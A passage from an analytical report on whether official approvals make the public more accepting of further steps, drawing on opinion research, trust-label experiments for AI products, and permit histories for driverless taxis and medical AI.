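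They attribute most of the growth in public support to the news media. In *The New York Times*, the share of marijuana articles that discussed medical uses rose sharply just before support began to grow. This doesn't entirely rule out a slippery slope. A vote on medical cannabis in one state is national news, so it could influence people everywhere without creating a difference in support between states. Some of the medical coverage may itself have been about such votes, in which case official approval would have affected opinion through the press. The timing of one newspaper's coverage isn't enough to show whether the approval or the coverage came first.

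Comparing states can at least show whether attitudes are changing even without legalisation. *The Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Cannabis Use and Associated Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study of young adults in two states, only one of which had legalised recreational use. Attitudes to cannabis became significantly more positive in both. A survey of the legalising state alone would have made the whole change look like an effect of the law. Suitable surveys are hard to find. *Public opinion and medical cannabis policies* compares Israel with Norway as a substitute for the preferred data, which were opinion surveys from before and after policy changes in different parts of one country.

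| Design | What it can rule out | What could still explain a rise in support for B |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys before and after A in one state | Very little | A national trend, news coverage or the results of A |
| Change in approving states compared with change elsewhere | A trend that all states share | A local trend that also produced the law |
| Random assignment to different stories about A | Differences between the people in each group | The story itself, with or without an approval |
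| Random assignment to read that A is approved or undecided, with the same facts and arguments | Trends, framing and the merits of A | Only the news of approval, though the effect may not last |

Researchers using the last design should ask about an unrelated proposal as well as A and B. If support for all three rises, news of the approval has probably made people more favourable to change in general. It would also help to ask people why they think the approval was given.

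Chen and Yeh's research on obscenity rulings, which used the random assignment of judges, comes close to this standard. But it measured attitudes to sex in general, not support for a proposed next step.

### Same-sex marriage and polygamy

The best-known recent dispute over a slope of this kind is whether legal same-sex marriage makes people more willing to accept polygamy. As with red-light cameras, Volokh thinks the answer depends on which principle people believe the law has endorsed. People who think same-sex marriage is right because marriages between two people are good for society have no new reason to accept a marriage of three, but those who think it is right because everyone may marry whomever they choose do have one. He found the second principle, and other broad ones like it, in politicians' speeches and readers' letters to newspapers.

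He also describes how A can make B more likely without anyone adopting a broad principle. Many people's first objection to polygamy is that marriage has traditionally meant one man and one woman. Anyone who has decided that tradition was not a good enough reason to deny marriage to same-sex couples will find it harder to use tradition against polygamy, though they may have other objections.

Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, agrees that allowing same-sex marriage makes polygamy somewhat more likely, but argues that the slide is not inevitable. Lister supports same-sex marriage and opposes polygamy, and thinks people can maintain both positions if they are willing to argue that the state should favour some forms of marriage as better than others. People who defend same-sex marriage by saying that the state should take no view of marriage give up that argument.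 Volokh also supports same-sex marriage and expected political obstacles to prevent the slide.

When Volokh wrote, polygamy had very little support. In a Gallup poll of May 2005, 6% of Americans called it morally acceptable and 92% called it wrong. A later rise in acceptance could reflect growing tolerance in sexual matters or the campaign for same-sex marriage. Volokh points out that if people accept polygamy because they heard the argument that everyone may marry whomever they choose, and would have accepted it even if same-sex marriage had stayed illegal, then the argument persuaded them rather than the law.

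Researchers could check whether acceptance of polygamy rose faster in each state after it legalised same-sex marriage, as Ofosu, Hehman and colleagues did for anti-gay bias, but they would need large samples. If 6% of people accept polygamy, a survey of 500 people in one state would find only about 30 who do, and chance differences in a few answers could hide a real effect or look like one.

### Learning or desensitization

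Even clear evidence that approval of A increases support for B would not show that the change in opinion was a mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy gives the example of people who oppose a broad market in human organs (B), but change their minds after seeing a limited market (A) work well. They may have learned that their fears were mistaken. They may also have met grateful recipients and stopped thinking about the moral harm. The writer remarks that some people call such a change learning and others call it desensitization.

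One way to tell the two apart is to ask what people would have thought if A had gone badly. Someone who is learning from a limited organ market would turn against a broad one if sellers' health suffered, whereas someone who has only got used to the idea would probably accept it anyway. If you can predict before a trial that you will favour the next step more afterwards whatever happens, the trial gives you no evidence.

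By this test, a shift towards B because it is now the middle option is not learning, since nobody has found out anything about B. A shift through shared justification can be learning if the authority knows something the public doesn't and its reason really applies to B. A shift through category re-appraisal falls between the two. People learn from the approval where the authority draws its line, but this helps only if the authority has a good reason for drawing it there.

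Volokh accepts that someone who opposes B may still sensibly support A if she has reason to doubt her judgement that B is bad. She must also be fairly confident that if A persuades others that B is good, it will persuade her too. Otherwise she may help to create a majority for something she still opposes.

Lister worries more about the harm of refusing. Someone who blocks A because others might draw the wrong lesson from it also prevents everyone, including herself, from drawing the right one. Lister would therefore presume against deciding on slippery slope grounds, with exceptions only under strict conditions, including good reason to believe that the slope can't be removed.

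The two conditions have different implications for people who oppose the same B. A woman who opposes a broad organ market because she fears that sellers will fall ill could support a limited one, since any medical records that changed other people's minds might change hers too. Her neighbour, who thinks it wrong to sell any part of the body, would not be swayed by those records and could easily be outvoted by people who were.

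## What regulatory approval does to trust in AI products

Most direct tests of whether approval makes people trust an AI product have used medical devices. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients about an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The patients read short labels describing the app, and the researchers varied eight items of information on them. The labels either mentioned regulatory approval or left it out, so the experiment compares approval with silence, unlike most of the experiments on legality.

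The main test was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between whole products instead of rating how much each feature matters. People asked to rate a feature may call it important because that sounds like the right answer, while choosing between products makes them give up one advantage to get another. Each patient saw 16 pairs of app labels and, for each pair, picked the app they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

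Eight items with two versions each make 2⁸ = 256 possible labels. The researchers used 32 of them, selected so that they could still estimate the effect of each item separately. In simplified form, their model of the choices was:

P(label chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₈x₈))

Each x is 1 or 0, depending on which version of an item the label shows, and each b is the weight patients gave to that item. To find the effect of approval, the researchers calculated the probability of patients choosing a label with and without approval, then averaged the difference. The table gives the results in percentage points, so a rise of 19 points would raise a label's chance of being chosen from 40% to 59%.

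| Change to the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Says the patient's doctor or nurse checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
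| External validation instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | No significant change | No significant change |

Regulatory approval increased trust more than any other item but ranked fourth for willingness to use the app, although the margins of error among the top four overlap. Patients gave great weight to the regulator's verdict and almost none to how the maker would audit the app for faults. This is consistent with deference, since people who rely on a regulator have little reason to study the audit arrangements. But the study's design partly explains the contrast, because both versions of the audit item promised some kind of audit, while approval was either present or absent.

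Zhu and colleagues also had patients rate four labels one at a time. Mentioning approval roughly doubled the odds that patients would agree more strongly that a label gave them all the information they needed. It also raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the app by 73%, and lowered the odds of greater doubt by 39% and of a stronger wish for a second opinion by 37%. It had no significant effect on whether patients would trust the app's results. The researchers adjusted these figures for how credible and informative patients found the label. Since approval improved those ratings, the adjustment may have removed part of its effect.

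Volokh's conjecture that people defer more on subjects they don't understand gets little support here. Approval raised trust by 25 points among patients with high health literacy and by 14 points among those with low health literacy. The high-literacy patients also responded more to accuracy, so they may have read the labels more closely. Patients who knew little about AI did rely more on the judgement of their own doctor or nurse. A professional's check raised their trust by 19 points, compared with 11 for patients who knew AI well. Zhu and colleagues report no such difference for approval.

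### Approval, accuracy and a clinician in the room

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of the same kind, with 3,000 American adults. Respondents imagined going to a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash and an AI would offer an initial diagnosis. Each respondent compared six pairs of visits and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers varied the features of the visits at random.

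| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
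| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues note that above-specialist performance was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. But that ratio depends on using an AI worse than a general practitioner as the baseline, and few patients would want such an AI. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), not much more than FDA approval does.

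Respondents in the experiment also knew how well the AI performed, as did those who read Zhu's labels. The 11 points are therefore the effect of approval on people who already know the AI's accuracy. Patients outside an experiment rarely know it, and approval could have a larger effect on them, partly because it suggests that the product works. But it could also have no effect if patients never hear of it, and Bracic and colleagues point out that clinics seldom tell patients about governance or performance.

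The Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical centre, has no legal power to keep an AI off the market, yet its certification had exactly the same effect as FDA approval. Respondents seem to have cared whether a competent body had looked at the AI, regardless of whether that body could have banned it. The is-ought heuristic predicts this if people value an approval as evidence of good judgement. A respected private institution could therefore start an attitude-altering slope without government action.

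### Labels that do not come from a regulator

Studies of general "trustworthy AI" labels have had mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about uses of AI such as hiring, medical diagnosis and music recommendations. Participants rated their trust in one high-stakes and one low-stakes use from 0 to 100, learned about a label issued by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, and then rated the same uses again with the label. Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes use and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes one.

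The same people answered before and after an explanation of the label, so some may have raised their ratings because they could see what the researchers were testing. People trusted labeled AI in a high-stakes use less than unlabeled AI in a low-stakes one. The foundation's auditors check data security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that accuracy was missing from the list and warned that a label without it could lead to "blind trust".

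Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This suggests that the issuer's standing matters, but people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust a new technology when anyone encourages them to.

Labels from private foundations often work, so official authority can't be the only thing that makes a label effective. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which separate groups saw an AI system with or without a label, which avoids the problem of asking the same people twice. In the largest, with 846 people, most of them in the UK, the label came from "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness" and raised intention to use the system by 0.55 points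 on a seven-point scale. The effect was at least twice as large in the two smaller experiments, but their participants were recruited through social media and direct messages, so those results probably overstate the effect in the general population.

Differences in what participants knew about the label may explain more of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group, and Scharowski's participants also read about their label. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood verification seals least, although they wanted verification most. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similar failures and cites an earlier suggestion that participants did not understand a label or were unfamiliar with it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy"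 or "reliable"* (2024), no specific person or body vouched for the technology, and the word "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people thought the AI in cars would abuse the information it held about them.

The robo-advisor paper also describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the product enough. Scharowski's figures are consistent with such diminishing returns, since the label had a larger effect in high-stakes uses, where trust started lower.

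To isolate the issuer's influence, researchers would have to keep the label and its explanation the same and change only who awards it. Bracic and colleagues came close by describing the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital in the same words. The Mayo Clinic's certification had an effect about 3 points larger than the local hospital's, so the issuer's reputation makes some difference. But even the local hospital's certification had more than two thirds of the effect of the FDA's approval.

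Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Better grades raised trust and intention to use the products. Participants rated products with no label about the same as those with a medium grade. They may have picked the middle of the scale because they had no basis for judging. But Pfeuffer also cites evidence that people often presume, without good grounds, that safeguards for AI are already in place in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. People who assume this may believe an AI system has been vetted even when no authority has examined or approved it.

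According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, when an AI system performs unreliably, people lose trust in it more sharply if it was certified, because the certificate led them to expect better. If so, the public failure of an approved AI could make people less willing to accept the next step.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company puts the CE mark on a high-risk AI system to declare that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The company itself assesses hiring software and most other stand-alone systems that the Act lists as high-risk, while many medical devices need an assessment by an outside body. A job applicant who takes the mark on hiring software as a regulator's approval is therefore mistaken. The mark is also no evidence that a system would be safe without human oversight, because the Act requires that people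 be able to oversee it.

### Whom people trust to vouch for AI

An approval should persuade only people who trust the body that gives it. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2023 survey that asked 982 American adults to imagine that their doctor used an AI tool to look for diabetic eye disease. Of these, 67% said it was "fairly" or "very" true that FDA approval of the tool was important to them.

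After adjustment for other characteristics, Republicans had less than half the odds of Democrats of calling approval important, and Black respondents had half the odds of white respondents. If these groups care less about approval because they have less confidence in the FDA, an approval will probably change fewer minds among them. The survey asked whether people wanted an approval, so it did not test how they would respond to one.

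Carmona Clavijo and colleagues found that people who were comfortable with the AI tool saw more need for FDA approval than people who were uneasy about it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people were comfortable partly because they assumed that somebody had checked the tool. If the same pattern holds for people who oppose B, approving A will sway them least.

People's general trust in AI may depend on how well they think the law protects them. *Trust in and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* uses a model in which the strongest influence on trust in AI is the belief that current laws and regulations are enough to keep it safe. This belief could make people more open to AI uses that no regulator has considered. But liking AI could also make people see less wrong with the rules.

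Carmona Clavijo and colleagues cite a Pew Research finding that 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of the largest technology companies in 2024, which suggests that many don't think the present rules are enough. But a person can want stricter rules while doubting that the present regulators would write or enforce them well.

When researchers ask who should certify AI, people often mention independence from the companies. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted auditors with no financial ties to the firms they audit, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interviewee thought users themselves should certify AI. Pfeuffer notes that people trust AI from universities and research institutes more than AI from private companies. People with these preferences would probably give less weight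 to tests that depend on the companies' cooperation.

### Accepting more autonomy

Nearly all these studies measure willingness to use the approved or labeled product under conditions the researchers describe. A patient's willingness to use an approved heart monitor that alerts her doctor does not show whether she would let it adjust her medication.

The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues is an exception, because it also measured attitudes to a second product. Some participants considered a labelled AI system that screened job applications and an unlabelled one that screened university applications. Others saw the same two systems without labels. Those who had seen a label trusted the university system less than the others did and were less inclined to use it. The experiment also had a low-stakes version, with systems that recommended music and television series.

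In the experiment, approval of one product made another look worse by comparison, which is the reverse of a slippery slope. Participants read that the second system had not received a label, so the result resembles the case in which an authority approves A and rejects B. Most people who hear of a real approval aren't reminded of the products it leaves out. The second system was also no more autonomous than the first, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a request for less supervision.

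Pfeuffer's study is another small test of whether approval spreads beyond the approved product. A better grade improved people's opinion of the fridge or voice assistant but not of the brand that made it. If that holds for real companies, a firm whose supervised system wins approval can't count on public goodwill towards its next one. But a single grade on an imaginary brand's product is a much weaker signal than years of official approvals.

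The strongest hint that approval does make people more accepting of the next step is Zhu's finding that it made patients less inclined to seek a second opinion. People who feel less need for a human check on an AI might object less if a company proposed removing such checks altogether. But the patients were deciding how far to rely on the approved app, in a scenario where their doctor or nurse had recommended it, and skipping an extra consultation is a smaller step than accepting an AI that no clinician supervises.

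If the effects that Bracic and colleagues estimated simply add up, an FDA-approved AI with no clinician present is still 7.3 points less attractive than an unapproved one with a clinician (11.1 − 18.4). Certification by the Mayo Clinic as well would put the unsupervised AI 3.8 points ahead. These sums are rough and uncertain, because the study estimated each feature's average effect, and Bracic and colleagues caution that their design can't evaluate combinations of approvals. The sums also assume that the FDA has approved the unsupervised AI. In a slippery slope, it would have approved only the supervised version, which gives people less reason to accept the unsupervised one.

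Researchers could use the rash scenario to test the slippery slope itself, by checking whether telling people that the FDA has approved the AI for use with a clinician present makes them more willing to accept its diagnosis without one.

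## Successive permissions for driverless cars and autonomous medical AI

Regulators usually have to give written reasons for a decision, and these can show whether an earlier approval contributed to a later one. A first permit may let a company build a safety record that justifies a wider permit, or a legal rule may stop officials from reopening questions they have already settled. People may also believe that a product needs less scrutiny because somebody has already vetted it. Only this last explanation depends on what people infer from the earlier approval.

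### California's first paid driverless rides

Two agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers. In 2018 the commission allowed free rides, with or without a safety driver, and in 2020 it adopted rules that let companies charge for both. To charge for driverless rides, a company mainly needed a DMV deployment permit and a plan for protecting passengers, and the commission set no minimum safety record.

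Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022. It planned to run up to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog.

Accumulated safety data can't explain this approval. In *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), the commission noted that self-driving cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in its pilot programmes, and that Cruise accounted for less than 1% of those miles. Its staff said they "cannot describe the net safety impact" of the cars, and relied on the service's narrow limits to keep the risk low. When taxi drivers asked the commission to wait for more data, it replied that the 2020 decision did not require any particular mileage.

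The commission also tried to prevent Cruise from treating the permit as approval of a larger service. It required a new safety plan for any change to the hours, area, type of road, speed or weather, because busier conditions bring different risks. Cruise objected, but the commission kept the requirement.

### The expansion of August 2023

Six months later, Cruise asked to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. At about the same time, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, applied for its first permit to charge for driverless rides. The city's transport agencies opposed both applications. The commission approved both on 10 August 2023, by three votes to one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) records.

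Cruise's first permit helped it win the second. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission cited its 2022 finding that Cruise's safety plan covered everything required. It was also encouraged that Cruise had reported only five collisions since getting the first permit, none of which caused injuries. Cruise described its limited night service as the gradual start the city was asking for.

The city had reached the opposite conclusion about the same period. It counted 92 unplanned stops reported in emergency calls between late May and December 2022, most of them by Cruise cars, and described cars that had blocked buses or run over a fire hose. The commission found these incidents concerning but dismissed them as "anecdotes". It also rejected the city's calculation that Cruise's cars had more injury collisions than human drivers, partly because the calculation rested on an estimated 790,000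 miles of driving.

That objection applies equally to the evidence in Cruise's favour. About 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would have a 99% chance of covering 790,000 miles without a death, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 90% chance. In the CPUC's press release on the vote (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist, but said he believed in their potential. He did not say that earlier permits had proved the technology safe.

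The legal rule did more to defeat the city's objections. The commission does not accept protests that would mean "relitigating a prior order", so the city could not use Cruise's application to argue that the conditions set in 2020 were too weak. The commission also refused to narrow the hours or area that the DMV had approved, because the DMV is responsible for judging whether the cars drive safely. A state appeals court upheld Waymo's permit in 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, the court found that the commission could reasonably rely on the DMV's greater expertise and had no duty to revisit the 2020 decision.

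This reliance is a form of deference, but the law had assigned the question to the DMV. Still, residents who hear that two agencies approved the cars may wrongly assume that both assessed how the cars drive, and so count the DMV's judgement twice.

Waymo's application shows that a company could get approval for a broad service without first getting approval for a limited one. *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records Waymo's argument that the limits on Cruise's first permit were irrelevant to its own. The 2020 decision did not require companies to expand in any particular order, so Waymo went straight to paid driverless service at all hours across the city.

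The vote was also a smaller step towards autonomy than it might seem. Both companies could already give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any time, so the new permits mainly let them charge. The city worried that commercial service would put many more cars on the road.

The companies described the decision more broadly than the commission had. Waymo's co-chief executive thanked the commission for a "vote of confidence", Automotive Dive reported. In a post quoted by Transport Topics, Cruise's chief executive called the vote "a signal to the country" that California prioritised progress. People who heard only these statements could have inferred that the state had judged driverless cars safe in general. Both executives had a commercial reason to encourage that inference, but their statements are not evidence that the public made it.

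### Cruise's suspension and Waymo's growth

In early October 2023, a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. In its suspension order, the California DMV wrote that Cruise had shown it a video ending at the first stop and had not mentioned that the car moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency.

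On 24 October, 75 days after the commission's vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Under the commission's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's paid driverless service too, so the legal link between the two approvals also applied to suspensions.

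In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu repeated his call for the commission to reverse the expansion of driverless cars. But less than three months later, the DMV allowed Waymo to expand into parts of Los Angeles. If officials had approved Cruise because they thought driverless cars in general had been vetted, its failure should have made them warier of Waymo too. The DMV's decision suggests that it judged each company separately, although it may have blamed Cruise's conduct more than the technology.

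The commission's staff ruled on Waymo's later expansion requests. The first was for parts of Los Angeles. Opponents asked for a review of the staff's approval, and the commissioners upheld it in June 2024. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes the staff's task as deciding whether a request is "within the scope of what has already been authorized".

| Date | New permission | How earlier approvals counted |
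|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Cruise may charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco | The 2020 decision set the conditions |
| August 2023 | Cruise may do so across the city at all hours | The commission cited its 2022 finding and Cruise's record since then |
| August 2023 | Waymo may charge for driverless rides across the city | The commission applied the 2020 conditions, deferred to the DMV and cited Waymo's record |
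| March 2024 | Waymo may expand into parts of Los Angeles | Staff checked its plan against the 2020 decision |
| August 2026 | Waymo may serve more of the state and use a new vehicle | Staff did the same |

San Diego's public transport agency opposed the 2026 expansion because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. It cited disruption during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. The commission's staff ruled that the agency was trying to reopen the 2020 decision, but they did ask Waymo for more information about major disruptions and about children riding alone. An opponent with new evidence had to either persuade the commission to change its general rules or take the evidence to the DMV.

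Officials also use past approvals to speed up routine decisions. In *Track 1A Decision*, Commissioner Baker (2026) proposed letting staff approve certain kinds of exemption that companies had already received, such as permission to use cars owned by a parent company. Baker argued that nobody had contested the earlier exemptions and that no safety problems had appeared.

A long series of approvals did not stop California's DMV from restricting Waymo when safety problems emerged. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. It was the second time that year that Waymo had halted freeway rides in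 the state over safety, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### The 40% finding about Tesla

A company can present an agency's finding as an endorsement even when the agency has approved nothing. In January 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Airbags had deployed 1.3 times per million miles before installation and 0.8 times afterwards.

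Tesla cited the figure in its defence, including in March 2018 after another driver died while using Autopilot. Two months later, NHTSA said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective. It had only made a quick comparison to see whether crashes had increased, and had not checked whether drivers were using Autosteer when they crashed.

Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the data and published its own analysis in 2019. It found that mileage was missing for most of the 43,781 cars. NHTSA had often counted crashes from before installation while treating the missing miles as zero, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. For example, if cars had 10 crashes in 10 million miles before installation, their true rate was 1 per million miles. If 4 million of those miles are missing from the records, the rate appears to be 1.67, and a rate that stayed at 1 after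 installation appears to have fallen by 40%.

In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. Tesla objected that the firm had ignored most of the cars. The analysis shows that the 40% figure was unreliable, but it does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars with complete records may be unusual.

People who trusted the figure for two years were deferring to an agency that had never tested the claim they believed. But Tesla used the figure to defend A, a system that requires an attentive driver. It is unknown whether the figure also made anyone more willing to accept cars without an attentive driver.

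### European approvals of Tesla's supervised system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW ran more than 1,000 tests of its own and checked Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the review "extremely rigorous" (The Next Web, 2026).

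When RDW announced the approval, it stressed that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver must stay in control. It later explained that the system was at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. This reason depends on monitoring a driver, so accepting it gives no new grounds for allowing a car that drives without supervision.

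The approval initially applied only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries can each decide whether to recognise it (Electrek, 2026). Approval across the whole EU requires a majority vote of member states, according to Carscoops' *Tesla just scored a huge self driving win in Europe* (2026).

Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, an RDW official, wanted other European countries to follow. "If it's good enough for the Netherlands, it's good enough for Europe," he told Reuters, in remarks repeated by EVwire. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was more cautious. It announced in June that it was considering the system on the basis of the Dutch approval, but was also assessing its safety in Finnish conditions. If enough countries make their own assessments too, their approvals will be partly independent evidence and not merely an information cascade.

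By the summer of 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system fitted, and RDW reported no relevant incidents. This is some evidence about A but much weaker evidence about B, because drivers may have prevented accidents that the system would have caused on its own. To judge B, regulators would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

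### IDx-DR and clearance by similarity

In medicine, the FDA allowed considerable autonomy at the first step. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. IDx-DR was the first device authorised to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

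The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The company used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that pose a low or moderate risk. The FDA's decision created a legal category that later devices could fall into.

Such devices can use the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is at least as safe and effective and does not raise different safety questions. EyeArt, another program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, received clearance this way in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate.

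In the 510(k) route, as in the belief mechanism, B gains acceptance because it resembles an approved A. But the law requires the two to have the same intended use, so software that prescribes drugs can't use IDx-DR as its predicate. A patient who has heard of IDx-DR might still conclude that the FDA lets AI make medical decisions, and apply that principle to prescribing.

Products judged legally similar can still end up very different from the original device, since each newly cleared product can serve as a predicate for the next. In a hypothetical scheme, a regulator accepts any test that detects at most two percentage points fewer cases than its predecessor. Five clearances could then lower the detection rate from 87% to 77%, a drop the regulator would have rejected in a single step. The actual law does not permit such a deliberate decline, but small differences can be hard to detect. The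 FDA reduces this danger for retinal software by requiring each new product to have its own clinical performance data.

Other devices have reached patients with fewer safeguards. DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip implant entered the American market through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. The Supreme Court had observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the route was "focused on equivalence, not safety". A patient who takes clearance as proof that the FDA has tested a device from scratch therefore infers too much about that device, even before she considers the next one.

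### From screening to prescribing

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot did not follow from IDx-DR by this legal route. The state only waived its own rules, and that waiver does not certify that the chatbot meets the FDA's standards for a device. The tasks also differ. IDx-DR is used to answer one question about a photograph, while a renewal may depend on the patient's other drugs, recent symptoms and whether the original prescription still makes sense.

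The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state has authorised it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Those decisions would be legal conditions for prescribing, whatever the public thought they meant. Much would depend on whether the FDA had examined the software's prescribing or only some narrower function.

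Some supporters of medical AI already treat government backing as a sign of progress towards autonomy. In January 2026, ARPA-H, a US government research agency, launched ADVOCATE, a programme to develop an AI agent for heart care that the FDA would authorise. *From assistance to autonomy* (Chen, Qin and Chen, 2026) presents the launch as a sign that such agents are moving from research towards use. But a government may fund a project because nobody has yet shown that the technology works. The paper also argues that the agents should support clinicians' judgement and not replace it, so it does not endorse unsupervised care.

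Critics can read an official decision broadly too, as Bressman did in likening Utah's waiver to a medical licence.

Utah's company is better placed than Tesla to show that B is safe, because doctors checked each order at first. If the doctors recorded their own decisions before seeing the chatbot's, the state could measure how often the two disagreed. Even if doctors checked 1,000 orders and found no dangerous errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a million renewals would include 3,000 dangerous errors, and officials would still need to decide whether that was acceptable.

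### What official records reveal about beliefs

Case histories are good evidence of what officials decided and how they justified it, but weaker evidence of what anyone believed. A commissioner who trusts a product because it already has a permit will probably still give legally recognised reasons, since a court may review them. Citing an earlier decision doesn't prove such trust, because the law may require the citation.

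When Cruise applied for its first paid driverless permit, San Francisco's agencies raised concerns and asked for further investigation. After seeing the cars in service, they formally protested against the expansion, and the city later went to court over Waymo's permit. Experience with the first step seems to have increased these opponents' resistance to the next.

Supporters' letters are harder to interpret. The commission received 20 timely letters in favour of Cruise's first application and 39 in favour of its second. According to the commission's summary, the letters mostly praised expected benefits, such as fewer collisions and easier travel for disabled people, rather than mentioning Cruise's existing permit. The increase could mean that the first permit made people more supportive, but it could equally mean that Cruise had become better at asking for letters.

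## How government safety testing of AI models is read

No AI company needs a permit from the government bodies that test AI models. Cruise, by contrast, needed permits from California's DMV, so the DMV could stop its driverless cars. In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives a government body early access to a new model, the testers look for dangerous abilities, and the developer then decides whether to release the model. People who mistake this testing for permission may think the model has passed, and might then accept it for work the testers never considered.

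### What the testers examine

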